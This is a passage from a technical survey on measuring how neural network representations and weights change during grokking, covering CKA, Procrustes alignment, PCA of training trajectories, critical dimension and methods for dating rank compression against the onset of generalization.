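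The exact values mean little, though, because TwoNN assumes that points spread evenly at small scales, and its results depend on the number of points sampled and the size of the neighbourhoods. Ruppik and colleagues therefore recommend looking at changes within a run rather than comparing values across architectures. They also found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a language model's activations raised the estimate by more than 1. Frequent measurement also takes a lot of computation, with 48 hours of processor time needed for each of their grokking runs.

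### Sharp curves from steady changes

The loop and dimension curves both turn sharply near grokking, but this doesn't prove that the representation changed suddenly. Suppose each number on the clock face also carries a random leftover of length s, at right angles to the circle and to the leftovers of all the other numbers. This adds 2s² to every squared distance. After normalizing for overall size, the loop's persistence is

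$$\frac{\sqrt{3+2s^2}-\sqrt{0.27+2s^2}}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

As s falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0, persistence rises from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.52 and 1.21. Each reduction in s raises persistence by more than the one before, although the circle never changes. The cleanup that Nanda and colleagues describe, in which weight decay removes the remains of memorization, would produce a curve of this kind. A steep late rise in persistence can therefore come from a circle that formed much earlier.

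### Similarity maps

A similarity map keeps track of which number each point represents, information that persistent homology and intrinsic dimension discard. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) computed the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the embeddings lie on circles, the similarity of a and b depends only on a − b, so the map has diagonal stripes.

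In an MLP trained with p = 53, the map was random at epoch 0. Stripes began to appear at epoch 300, as training accuracy reached its maximum, and were clearer at epoch 450, as test accuracy began to rise. By epoch 1,200, the whole map had a regular pattern. Salah and Yevick propose using the stripes to predict grokking, but four maps are too few to show how far in advance the stripes could predict it.

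When they froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the map stayed random and the network didn't grok. But in Yudin's division run, the embeddings barely moved and the network still generalized.

### Separating the encoder from the readout

None of these measures asks whether the network can turn its representation into answers. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, address this by splitting the network into two parts:

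$$f(x)=W\,\phi(x)$$

The encoder φ is the part of the network that computes the last hidden vector, and the readout W is the final linear layer, which turns that vector into scores.

To measure the encoder, they group the hidden vectors by correct answer, so that in modular addition all the pairs with the same sum form one cloud. They then project the clouds onto n random dimensions and ask whether a flat boundary can still separate them. If q(n) is the probability that it can, and N is the width of the hidden vector, the critical dimension is

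$$N_{\text{crit}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(1-q(n)\big)$$

The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which separation succeeds half the time. If separation always failed below 10 dimensions and always succeeded from 10 upwards, the critical dimension would be 9. A low value means that the clouds stay separable even after most of the information is lost.

Chou and colleagues compare two answers at a time, using 30 randomly chosen vectors from each. Thomas Cover showed that a flat boundary in 30 dimensions can separate 60 random points with arbitrary labels half the time. A representation that isn't organized by answer should therefore have a critical dimension of about 30, which serves as a baseline.

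The measure depends on both whether a good boundary exists and how easy separation is in a typical direction. For example, suppose two bell-shaped clouds have centres 4 apart, and each has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the centres. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of points correctly, however wide the clouds are sideways. If the points are projected onto a line at 45° to the best direction, accuracy is 97.5% when the sideways standard deviation is 0.2. It falls to 65% when the sideways standard deviation is 5, so the wider clouds have the higher critical dimension.

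### A gradual fall in critical dimension

Chou and colleagues trained an MLP and a transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and sparse parity. In sparse parity, the network must determine whether three particular bits in a 40-bit string contain an odd or even number of ones. The input doesn't indicate which three bits matter. They used three seeds for each of the six model-task combinations and analyzed about 200 checkpoints per run, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

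In all six, the critical dimension fell gradually through training. Roughly 20–80% of the drop measured on training inputs, and 5–50% of the drop on test inputs, came before grokking onset. Onset here means the first checkpoint at which smoothed test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum and stays above it for at least three checkpoints. For parity, where guessing is right half the time, the threshold is 60% accuracy. Both thresholds are reached much earlier than the usual 90% or 95% accuracy, so the early part of the drop happened while the network was doing little better than guessing on test inputs.

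This is evidence against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account of grokking, which Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in 2023. In that account, the network first fits the training data with nearly fixed features and only later learns features that generalize, so the critical dimension should stay flat until onset.

The test figures are better evidence than the training figures, because a network can separate its training examples just by memorizing them. At the low end, only 5% of the fall came before onset. That is close to what the strict account predicts, so the evidence against it is stronger for some combinations than for others. Sparse parity in the transformer adds little evidence, because only one of its three seeds clearly grokked.

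The logarithmic schedule also makes it harder to rule out sudden drops late in training. In the permutation MLP's run of 10,000 epochs, checkpoints near epoch 5,000 would have been more than 200 epochs apart.

### Where the jump arises

If the encoder improves gradually, the sudden jump has to arise between the hidden vectors and the accuracy curve. Part of it may come from the accuracy metric, which counts a test pair as correct only if the right answer has the highest score. The right answer's score can therefore gain on the others for thousands of steps without affecting accuracy. If it overtakes them on many test pairs at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

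Chou and colleagues argue that the readout adapts to the training data faster than the encoder learns features that generalize. To test this, they measured how closely the similarities between hidden vectors matched a table of which inputs share an answer. Under simplifying assumptions such as a frozen encoder and squared loss, a new readout would begin to learn faster from vectors with a better match. Before onset, the match was better on training inputs than on test inputs. This gap was typically largest between memorization and onset, then shrank, and it was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

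That evidence is indirect. The gap shows that the encoder had organized the training inputs by answer better than it had the test inputs. It is reasonable to infer that a readout learning from the encoder's hidden vectors would favour the training data, but the formula uses only those vectors and the labels, not the weights of the network's actual readout.

Training a new output layer on the same vectors is a more direct test. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's runs, such a layer generalized much earlier than the network's own, so at least part of the delay arose in the network's output layer.

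Chou and colleagues also used the split to question the MNIST example. That example starts with weights six times their normal size and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased and the accuracy of a freshly trained readout fell, so the encoder was getting worse. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, both these signs and the delay disappeared. They therefore call the original case spurious grokking.

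Tang and colleagues based their MNIST experiments on the same recipe, with a range of initial weight sizes. The diffuse loops they found may therefore reflect a damaged representation as well as the lack of a cycle in the task.

### Why one curve can stay flat while another moves

Because each measure discards different information, a single change can have very different effects on them. These are some changes that could happen to numbers on a circle:

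| Change | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension | Longest loop | Frequency strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers trade places | Stays at 2 | Stays at 1 | Unchanged | Change |
| The numbers crowd into two-thirds of the circle | Falls slightly | Stays at 1 | Disappears | Change |
| The numbers spread out to fill a disc | Stays at 2 | Rises to 2 | Nearly disappears | Change |
| The circle doubles in size | Stays at 2 | Stays at 1 | Unchanged after normalization | Quadruple |

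Critical dimension depends on whether the hidden vectors for inputs with the same answer sit together. Swapping hidden vectors between input pairs with different answers leaves the rank, dimension and loops of the whole cloud unchanged, but can raise the critical dimension to the level of random points. Two networks can also lower it in different ways. Chou and colleagues found that the centres of the clouds for each answer became more similar in direction in MLPs and less similar in transformers.

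If only the readout changes, every curve computed from the hidden vectors stays flat, even if test accuracy jumps.

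## Comparing representations from different steps

The effective rank, intrinsic dimension, loops, frequency strengths and critical dimension of a representation all stay the same when the whole cloud of vectors rotates. If a network kept rotating its circles throughout the plateau, all of these measures would stay constant. To detect this rotation, a researcher has to compare the vectors themselves at two steps. Simply subtracting one table of vectors from the other gives much the same result for a harmless rotation as for a complete reorganization.

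### A circle turned by 90 degrees

Take the five numbers on a circle of radius 1 from the earlier example and turn the circle by 90°. Each number moves by 1.41, which is more than the 1.18 between neighbours. If X and Y are the tables of positions before and after, with one row per number, the raw distance between them is

$$\lVert X-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{5\times 2}\approx 3.16$$

Two circles of this size in entirely different sets of neurons are also 3.16 apart. But the turned circle still encodes the same thing, because every number keeps the same neighbours at the same distances.

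Orthogonal alignment, also known as Procrustes analysis, removes the rotation before measuring the distance:

$$d_P(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

Q can be any rotation or reflection. The one that minimizes the distance is $Q=UV^\top$, where $Y^\top X=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $Y^\top X$. The squared distance is then $\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2$ minus twice the sum of the singular values. For the turned circle, the singular values are both 2.5, so the squared distance is 5 + 5 − 10 = 0.

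Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives a similarity between 0 and 1 instead of a distance. After subtracting the mean of each column, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

This is the same as building a map of the dot products between all pairs of inputs at each step, then taking the cosine similarity of the two maps. Salah and Yevick drew similar maps at four epochs, but divided out the length of each vector. A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the turned circle has a CKA of 12.5/12.5 = 1 with the original. CKA also stays the same if the whole representation grows or shrinks.

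Krishnagopal's covariance matrices need a different measure. For two of them, ρ and σ, Krishnagopal uses the Bures distance,

$$d_B(\rho,\sigma)=\sqrt{2-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho}}}$$

which runs from 0 for identical matrices to 1.41 for matrices with no direction in common. The four measures respond differently to simple changes in the circle:

| Change | Raw distance | Procrustes distance | CKA | Bures distance |
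|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circle turns by 90° in its plane | 3.16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The circle moves to two unused neurons | 3.16 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| The numbers rearrange from frequency 1 to frequency 2 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 |
| The circle doubles in size | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1 | 0 |

The third row matters most for modular addition. Procrustes and CKA detect this change, but the Bures distance does not because the two circles have the same covariance matrix.

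If embeddings are made of circles and the dot product of two numbers' embeddings depends only on the difference between the numbers, the CKA between two steps is the cosine similarity of their lists of frequency strengths. In the earlier example, where frequencies 20 and 35 went from strengths of 60 and 40 to 0 and 100, the CKA would be 0.55.

CKA gives strong directions far more weight than weak ones, so a circle that is only starting to form barely affects it. If an embedding contains a circle of radius 1 and another of radius 0.3, removing the smaller one leaves a CKA of 0.996 with the original. Unrelated representations can also have a CKA well above zero when there are few inputs. For random tables with n rows and d columns, the expected value is about d/(d + n), so two unrelated random embedding tables with 113 rows and 128 columns have a CKA of about 0.53. For 512 hidden units on all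 12,769 pairs, the expected value is only 0.04, so it helps to measure hidden activations on many inputs.

### When the rotation matters

A rotation is harmless only if the rest of the network turns with it. If h is a hidden vector and W the readout, the logits are

$$Wh=(WQ^\top)(Qh)$$

so when the hidden vectors turn by Q, the readout has to become $WQ^\top$ to give the same answers. Suppose the five possible answers sit on a circle, the hidden vectors turn by 90° and the readout stays where it was. The hidden vector for the answer 2 is now at 234° instead of 144°. The score for 2 falls from 1 to 0, while 3, at 216°, scores 0.95. The network now gives an answer one too high on every pair, although the CKA with the earlier representation is still 1.

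During the plateau, a rotation of all the hidden vectors that the readout didn't follow would spoil the answers to the training pairs as well as the test pairs. Training accuracy stays near 100%, so either the hidden vectors don't rotate much or the readout adjusts to match, and such a rotation can't explain the delay in generalization. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that a freshly fitted readout generalizes before the network's own does, and Chou and colleagues look for the same delay with a similar probe. That delay must come from something that affects training and test pairs differently.

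There is some evidence that, in networks that have grokked, the output layer reads mostly the same directions that the last MLP layer writes to. Mehendale and Chopra compared the 11 main directions of each and found an average alignment of 0.885, where 1 means that the two sets span the same space. They measured trained networks, so the result doesn't show how the alignment developed. A similar alignment between attention and the MLP was equally high in runs that never grokked.

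Large rotations do occur within single runs of other networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares the Pythia-70M language model at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A fit that explained 91% of the variance in one layer's activations at its own checkpoint did worse than predicting the mean at the other checkpoint. After a rotation, it explained 73%. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated version was about 0.72, which corresponds to an angle of 44°. In a small transformer trained on a bracket language, the change between steps 30,000 and 58,000 was much smaller, with 90–95% of the variance explained before alignment and 98–99.9% after it.

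Part of any such improvement can come from fitting noise. A rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 adjustable angles, so a researcher should fit it on some of the inputs and measure the improvement on others. This is harder with embeddings, which have only 113 rows to split when p = 113.

### A similarity matrix over steps

Computing CKA for every pair of checkpoints gives a square matrix with the training steps along both sides and 1s on the diagonal. In a heat map of this matrix, a slow, steady change appears as a bright band along the diagonal that fades to either side. An abrupt change between two stable periods appears as two bright blocks that touch at a corner. If the representation returns to an earlier state, a bright patch appears away from the diagonal. A curve of step-to-step change cannot show this return because it compares only consecutive steps.

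Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, made such matrices for image classifiers. They trained the networks for 4,000 epochs, continuing long after the networks had fitted the training data, and compared each layer with itself at closely spaced epochs. The matrices for several layers had two or three distinct blocks. The blocks were clearer in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network, and all the transformer's layers moved from one block to the next at about the same time. In convolutional networks trained with Adam, the first layer ended up more like its random starting state than its state at the epoch with the best test performance.

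Sharon and Dar connect the blocks with three phases of training: learning general features, memorizing unusual or mislabelled images, and continuing to train after fitting the training data perfectly. They used the training error to date the start of the third phase, but they marked the boundary between the first two by hand from the CKA diagrams. Any match between that boundary and the blocks is therefore partly a result of how they chose the boundary. The networks also didn't grok, so the three phases may not apply to modular addition.

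The same plot would take little compute for a grokking run if the researcher compared only a few hundred steps. For example, 400 checkpoints need about 80,000 comparisons. Comparing each step with the next 100 would be enough to search for fast events. For 40,000 steps, that takes about four million comparisons, instead of the 800 million needed to compare every pair.

### Speed, length and turning

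Once a researcher has chosen a distance d, the speed of a representation between two checkpoints Δ steps apart is

$$v_t=\frac{d(R_t,R_{t+\Delta})}{\Delta}$$

Computing it with both raw and Procrustes distances is useful, because a high raw speed with an aligned speed near zero means that the representation is turning without reorganizing. The path length L is the sum of the distances between consecutive checkpoints. Krishnagopal divides it by the direct distance from the first checkpoint to the last and calls the result tortuosity. A straight path has a tortuosity of 1. The turning angle θ compares the directions of two consecutive movements, $D_t=R_{t+\Delta}-R_t$ and $D_{t+\Delta}$:

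$$\cos\theta_t=\frac{\langle D_t,D_{t+\Delta}\rangle}{\lVert D_t\rVert\,\lVert D_{t+\Delta}\rVert}$$

The angle is 0° on a straight path, about 90° on a random walk in many dimensions, and 180° when the representation jumps back and forth at every step.

Length and turning both depend on the checkpoint interval. In a random walk whose steps have length s, the movements over Δ steps mostly cancel, and the net displacement is about $s\sqrt{\Delta}$. A run of T steps has T/Δ such segments, so the measured length is

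$$L(\Delta)\approx\frac{T}{\Delta}\,s\sqrt{\Delta}=\frac{sT}{\sqrt{\Delta}}$$

Measuring every 100 steps instead of every step makes the path look ten times shorter. Real training is presumably a mixture of steady drift and something closer to noise. If the drift has length m per step, the measured length is $T\sqrt{m^2+s^2/\Delta}$. With a drift of 1 and random steps of 10 over 40,000 steps, the same run gives very different results:

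| Checkpoint interval | Measured length | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 402,000 | 89° |
| 100 | 56,600 | 60° |
| 500 | 43,800 | 34° |

The path of the representations looks directionless when sampled at every step, but fairly direct and about a ninth as long when sampled every 500 steps. Neither description is wrong, but lengths and angles measured at different sampling intervals aren't comparable.

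Krishnagopal trained networks to identify the signs of the first one, two, three or four of ten random inputs. Each update used the whole training set, so her record of 180 epochs contains every step. Measured at every step, tortuosity rose with the number of inputs that mattered, from 1.26 for one to 2.05 for four. When she kept only every 20th checkpoint, these values fell to 1.09 and 1.71. The drop for four inputs was 16%, whereas the tortuosity of a pure random walk would have dropped by 78%, so most of the movement was smooth at this scale. The order of the four tasks was the same at every spacing, but comparing tasks measured at different spacings could have reversed it. The three-input task measured at every step had a tortuosity of 1.84, higher than the four-input task measured at every 20th.

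She also found that, among networks trained on the same task, those with higher tortuosity changed more over 30 further epochs, but the direct distance from start to finish didn't predict this. One simple explanation could be that a network still moving quickly at epoch 180 has already travelled a longer path and will also change more afterward. Comparing networks with the same speed at epoch 180 would test this.

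### Principal components of a whole run

Researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA) to plot a path through thousands of dimensions. They flatten the representation or the weights at each step into a row, stack the rows, and subtract the average row. PCA then finds the direction along which the rows vary most, the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The first two components often account for most of the variance and trace a smooth curve when plotted, but this does not by itself show that training follows a simple, low-dimensional path.

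Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk gives the same picture. When the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for a share

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance. This comes to 61% for the first component, 76% for the first two (which they round to 80%) and 95% for the first 12. The result doesn't depend on the distribution of the individual steps, as long as they average to zero and spread over enough directions.

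In a random walk in many dimensions, each new step is almost at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the squared distance between two points on the walk grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The early and late points are furthest apart, so the first principal component runs from early to late. Over a walk of n steps, the position along component k at step t follows $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, which is a smooth wave even though the walk itself is jagged.

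For a random walk, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola whose tip falls halfway through the record. In a grokking run, a researcher could easily mistake this tip for a change of phase. One check is to cut off the last quarter of the record and repeat the analysis. If a record of 40,000 steps is cut to 30,000, the tip of a random walk moves from step 20,000 to step 15,000, but a real turning point in training should stay at the same step.

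A steady drift makes the first component account for even more of the variance. In a run of 40,000 steps, its share can reach 90% even if the random part of each step is 47 times as long as the drift, because the random movements largely cancel while the drift adds up. A share of 90% therefore shows that the run has a consistent long-term direction, but we can learn very little from it about the individual steps.

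To compare their formula with real training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the 25 million weights of an image classifier at every step in the first, middle and last 1,500 steps of a 150,000-step run. The variances of the components matched those of a random walk, except that the first was much larger, as it would be with a strong drift. A smaller linear model behaved more like a random walk with a pull towards a centre. Both results are for weights, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for representations during grokking.

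### The path of the weights in Grokfast

The closest thing to an every-step PCA of a grokking run is also a study of weights. Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 and applied PCA to all 423,000 weights at every iteration. They compared ordinary training with their own method, which strengthens the slowly changing part of the gradient and makes the network generalize sooner. In their plot, the two networks follow separate paths through weight space.

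Lee and colleagues also report how far the network moved during ordinary training. Averaged over five runs, the distance was about 970 from the start to step 500, when the network had fitted its training data, and about 563,700 from step 500 to step 300,000. They conclude that the network moves much further to generalize than to memorize.

The table gives the direct distance from the start to step 300,000 as 570.7, which is more than the sum of the distances for the two stages, 0.97 and 563.7. This is impossible for ordinary distances, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and the figures for the faster method have the same problem. Squared distances can exceed the sum in this way, so the table may contain those. If so, the second stage covered about 24 times the distance of the first, not 580 times. A random walk would also give a ratio of about 24, because its typical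 distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, and the second stage had 599 times as many steps. The 0.97 is unreliable either way, because its standard deviation of 2.2 is about as large as five non-negative numbers with that average can have, which implies that almost all of it came from one run.

The final state is also a poor marker for generalization. The network had reached 95% accuracy by step 39,890, so the second distance also reflects about 260,000 later steps of training. Lee and colleagues could have calculated the distance from memorization to grokking onset, and the length of the path between them, from their record, but they don't report either.

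### Rebuilding a network from a few components

A PCA plot can't show whether the directions it leaves out affect the network's performance. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, tested this by rebuilding the trained network from a few components and measuring its accuracy. Xu trained transformers of three sizes, with 315,000 to 2.2 million weights, on addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97 all at once. The three tasks shared the main body of the network but had separate output layers. Xu trained each size with five strengths of weight decay, and all 15 settings grokked.

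The first component of the weight trajectory accounted for 90–97% of the variance, and the first three for more than 96%. Xu rebuilt networks by projecting the total change in their weights onto the first few components and adding the result to the initial weights. Two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the original accuracy on every task. Xu concludes that learning follows a few directions in weight space that involve coordinated changes across all the matrices.

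The variance figures are less striking than they look because Xu measures changes from the initial weights without subtracting the average change, which increases the first component's share. By the same reasoning as before, a pure random walk measured this way would have 81% of its variance in the first component and 93% in the first three.

Weight decay could account for much of the rest. In the settings for which Xu gives the time of grokking, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by more than 99% before the network generalized. Every later checkpoint would then differ from the initial weights by roughly the same large vector, the negative of those weights. This direction would be the first principal component even if it had nothing to do with arithmetic. Comparing the first component with the initial weights would show how large this effect is.

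The reconstruction test is still useful because it measures how accurate a network rebuilt from the directions is, and variance is a poor guide to that. When Xu simplified each weight matrix separately and kept about 88% of its squared change, accuracy was still at chance. Three trajectory components accounted for more than 96% of the variance in every setting, but in one setting of the smallest model, a network rebuilt from the first three had an average accuracy of only 57%, compared with 99% for the original. Reaching 99% of the original accuracy took at least three components and sometimes more than 30.

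But the test is easier to pass than it seems, because the components come from a record that includes late training. Checkpoints near the end are almost the same as the final network, so a combination of a few of them can rebuild it however complicated the path training took. In the extreme case, the single direction from the initial weights to the final ones rebuilds the network perfectly. Even for a random walk measured from its start, five components recover about 96% of the squared distance to the endpoint.

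For the same reason, it isn't surprising that trajectory components did better than methods that use only the final weights. Reducing each matrix to rank 64 gave an average accuracy of 3–87%, depending on the setting, while five trajectory components gave 93–99%. Each of those components is a list with one entry for every weight, so five of them take up more space than the change they rebuild. The comparison reveals something about how the final matrices are organized, but it doesn't show that a network could have learned using only five directions.

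A more demanding test would use components from checkpoints before grokking onset to reconstruct the network after onset. Success would mean that the early path already contained the directions needed for generalization. Honarvar's spacing test, described earlier, suggests also checking whether the directions change when the checkpoints are further apart, because in that test they did, even though the reconstruction was nearly perfect.

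Xu's results also don't establish what happens to the representations. In the comparison above, Xu kept the token embeddings and output layers at their final trained values and rebuilt only the layers between them. The test therefore started with the fully trained embedding table, where many studies look for circles. Hidden activations can also follow a sharply curved path even when the weights move in a straight line, because each layer applies a nonlinear function.

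### What grokking studies have compared

Several grokking studies use alignment or CKA, but not to compare different training steps. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses CKA to check whether different optimizers lead to the same solution for addition modulo 31. It compares trained networks that started from different initial weights. It finds that networks trained with other optimizers are about as similar to a reference as networks trained the same way as the reference are to one another.

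*Beyond Embedding Transfer* (2026) comes closer, because it follows one quantity through training. It starts networks from another network's embeddings and measures how far the embeddings later move from that start. At each measured step, it takes the 12 strongest patterns across the numbers in the embedding table and compares the space they span with the space at the start. Rotating the embedding dimensions doesn't change this measure, so it avoids the coordinate problem. But the measure gives all 12 patterns equal weight. It also compares each step only with the start, so it can't distinguish a network that has stopped changing from one that keeps moving at a constant distance from the start.

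Another option is to compare quantities that don't depend on coordinates, which avoids the need for alignment. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) fits linear maps to the activations of transformers trained on addition modulo 53 and follows their eigenvalues, the factors by which a map stretches or turns its basic directions. Before grokking, the eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. At grokking they moved onto the circle, as a pure rotation requires. The number of dimensions involved kept growing afterwards if weight decay continued. Eigenvalues can show when a rotational mechanism appears, but they don't measure how far the representation moved.

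Other studies compare only a few steps. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), for example, plots principal components of the representation at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. If a researcher fits the axes separately at each step, even the axes' signs and order can change between plots, so a circle may appear to flip when the representation hasn't changed.

No published study appears to have applied CKA or Procrustes alignment to consecutive steps of a densely recorded grokking run. Krishnagopal has the method and a record of every step, but her tasks don't involve grokking. For the one-layer transformer described earlier, aligning each of the 40,000 embedding tables with the next would probably take only minutes. Until someone does this, nobody knows whether the representation stays fixed during the plateau, rotates together with its readout, or reorganizes in bursts too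 short for the usual checkpoints to capture.

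## Dating internal changes against generalization

Many explanations of grokking depend on whether an internal change came before or after generalization. If weight matrices lose rank before test accuracy rises, the loss of rank might cause the network to generalize, but if they lose it afterwards, it is more likely to be a by-product. Both changes are gradual, so a researcher first has to assign each one to a single training step, and different methods can give answers thousands of steps apart.

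### Four ways to date a change

A threshold crossing is the first logged step at which a quantity passes a fixed level, such as 95% test accuracy. It can be identified during the run, but someone has to choose the level. The steepest slope marks the step at which the quantity changes fastest. It needs no level, but noise also creates steep slopes, so researchers usually smooth the curve first.

A change-point method fits one simple curve to the measurements before a candidate training step and another to those after it. It repeats this for every candidate and selects the step with the smallest total error, so the date depends on which curve shapes the researcher allows. Truong describes a related method by Miller and colleagues, who fit a single formula to the training and test accuracy curves and use the fit to estimate when accuracy jumps and how sharply.

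Tang and colleagues got their 1,000-step lag from cross-correlation, which compares two whole curves and does not identify when either one changed. A long drift late in training can therefore lengthen the measured lag.

To see how much these choices matter, suppose that the rank of a matrix stays at 100 until step 10,000 and then follows

$$r(t)=20+80\,e^{-(t-10{,}000)/2{,}000}$$

Suppose also that the program logs the rank every 250 steps and that grokking onset comes at step 11,000. Threshold crossings and steepest slopes give these dates:

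| Rule | Date | Lag from onset |
|---|---|---|
| First step below 99% of the maximum | 10,250 | −750 |
| First step with half of the fall complete | 11,500 | +500 |
| First step with 90% of the fall complete | 14,750 | +3,750 |
| Steepest slope, no smoothing | 10,250 | −750 |
| Steepest slope, average of 5 points centred on each step | 10,750 | −250 |
| Steepest slope, average of the latest 5 points | 11,250 | +250 |
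| Steepest slope, average of 11 points centred on each step | 11,250 | +250 |

The change comes before generalization under three of these rules and after it under the other four. The thresholds give different dates because some mark the start of the fall and others the end. Smoothing moves the steepest slope later because the fall starts suddenly and tails off slowly.

In real runs, too, the measured lag depends on the method. Mehendale and Chopra trained an MLP with 128 hidden units on addition modulo 97, using 15 seeds, and onset came at step 12,633 on average. The effective rank of the first weight matrix dropped below 99% of its maximum about 6,400 steps after onset and fell fastest at about 9,700 steps after. Cross-correlation gave a lag of 12,500 steps. All three methods place the rank drop after onset, but the largest lag is about twice the smallest.

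### Rank compression in 29 transformers

Mehendale and Chopra's main evidence on timing comes from a one-layer transformer similar to the one Nanda and colleagues studied. They trained it on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, and 29 of 30 seeds reached 95% test accuracy, their threshold for the onset of generalization, within 25,000 steps. All 29 had memorized the training data by step 250, but their onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. An internal change that depends on memorization should therefore come at about the same step in every run, while one that depends on generalization should come later in runs with later onsets.

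Mehendale and Chopra measured the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the MLP layer. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so the random initial weights shrink to 2% of their original size by step 4,000. Random weights spread over all directions, so their decay lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value whether or not the network groks. Mehendale and Chopra therefore looked for the steepest fall in effective rank after step 4,000, using a checkpoint every 250 steps and a centred five-point average.

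The steepest fall came an average of 905 steps after onset, with a standard deviation of 506, and it came after onset in 27 of the 29 seeds. The two dates had a correlation of 0.99. The date of compression varied by thousands of steps from seed to seed, which wouldn't have happened if compression followed memorization at a fixed delay, so the evidence that it follows generalization is strong. Mehendale and Chopra trained 15 of the seeds only after settling on the measure, and the result held in those, with an average lag of 850 steps.

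Seven transformers that memorized the training data but never grokked served as controls. After step 4,000, the effective rank fell by 15–23% in the controls and by about 60% in the networks that grokked. However, six of the controls had weaker weight decay, which by itself slows the removal of unused directions. In the one control with the same weight decay as the networks that grokked, the effective rank fell by 15%.

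It is fairer to compare all the seeds with the same weight decay at the same training step. At step 15,000, 21 seeds had grokked, eight would grok later, and one never would. Accounting for 99% of the squared size of the MLP input matrix took an average of 22 directions in the seeds that had grokked, an average of 67 in those that would grok later, and 81 in the one that never did.

### How precise the 900 steps are

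The average lag of 905 steps is 3.6 times the checkpoint interval but slightly shorter than the 1,000-step smoothing window, so the lag in any one run is uncertain. In five of the 15 held-out seeds, it was 500 steps or less, which is at most two checkpoint intervals. The average is more precise, since 29 seeds with a standard deviation of 506 steps give a standard error of about 94 steps.

Averaging over seeds can't remove a bias that affects every run, though. Mehendale and Chopra tested their method on two artificial curves. It dated a sudden drop two checkpoints too early and a 1,000-step ramp exactly, and they conclude that any bias makes the lag look shorter. The lopsided curve above is a counterexample, since the same settings date its steepest point 750 steps late, an error equal to most of the lag they report. Their networks probably don't behave like that curve. In their runs, the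 fall began on average about 2,800 steps before its steepest point, but the same procedure would give a gap of only 1,000 steps on the lopsided curve.

The lag also depends on the accuracy threshold. On average, test accuracy passed 50% about 1,060 steps before it passed 95%, so placing the onset at 50% would lengthen the lag to nearly 2,000 steps. The timing of the start of the fall, defined by a slope of at least 20% of the steepest one, relative to generalization depends even more on the accuracy threshold. The fall started after test accuracy first reached 10% in 28 of 29 seeds, but after it reached 50% in only four. On average, it started about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95%. Compression in the transformer therefore starts while test accuracy is rising and is fastest once the rise is over.

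The lag in the MLP seems to come from a different process. Mehendale and Chopra found that the rank began to fall after onset in all 45 runs across three tasks, but they traced the fall to ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. Late in training, nearly all of the optimizer's estimates of gradient size had dropped below ε, so it behaved like plain gradient descent with a very large learning rate, and the largest directions of the matrix kept growing. When they raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ at step 20,000, the rank rose slightly instead of falling. A change can therefore lag onset in every run even if grokking doesn't require it.

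### Counting the directions that the outputs need

Effective rank describes all the weights, including those that no longer affect the answers. To find out how many directions a network uses, Mehendale and Chopra kept only the k largest singular directions of a matrix, set the rest to zero, and looked for the smallest k that preserved the network's behaviour.

Test accuracy is a poor way to judge whether behaviour is intact. An answer changes only when a wrong score overtakes the right one, so as the lead of the right answer grows, a researcher can delete more directions without losing accuracy. In the MLP, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from 110 to 65 between steps 12,500 and 20,000, but the typical lead of the right answer more than quadrupled over the same period. Mehendale and Chopra therefore also required the outputs themselves to stay within 10%:

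$$\lVert f_{[k]}-f\rVert\le 0.1\,\lVert f\rVert$$

Here $f$ contains the outputs on all test pairs, and $f_{[k]}$ contains those after the deletion. By this criterion, the MLP needed about 122 of 128 directions both before onset and at step 20,000, so the apparent narrowing came from the growing lead.

The narrowing did occur in the transformer, where each matrix needed 27–53 directions 3,000 steps before onset, 11–17 at onset, and 9–14 another 3,000 steps later. Mehendale and Chopra call this subspace crystallization.

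This count gives a different date from effective rank, even for the same matrix in the same runs. For the MLP input matrix, the count was halfway through its decline 862 steps before onset, while effective rank fell fastest 905 steps after it. Weight decay could explain the gap. When the outputs stop depending on a direction, the count excludes it immediately, but the weights in that direction remain and still contribute to the effective rank. Weight decay multiplies them by 0.999 per step, so they take about 700 steps to halve and 2,300 to shrink to a tenth. If this explanation is right, weaker weight decay should widen the gap, which would be easy to test in networks that still grok.

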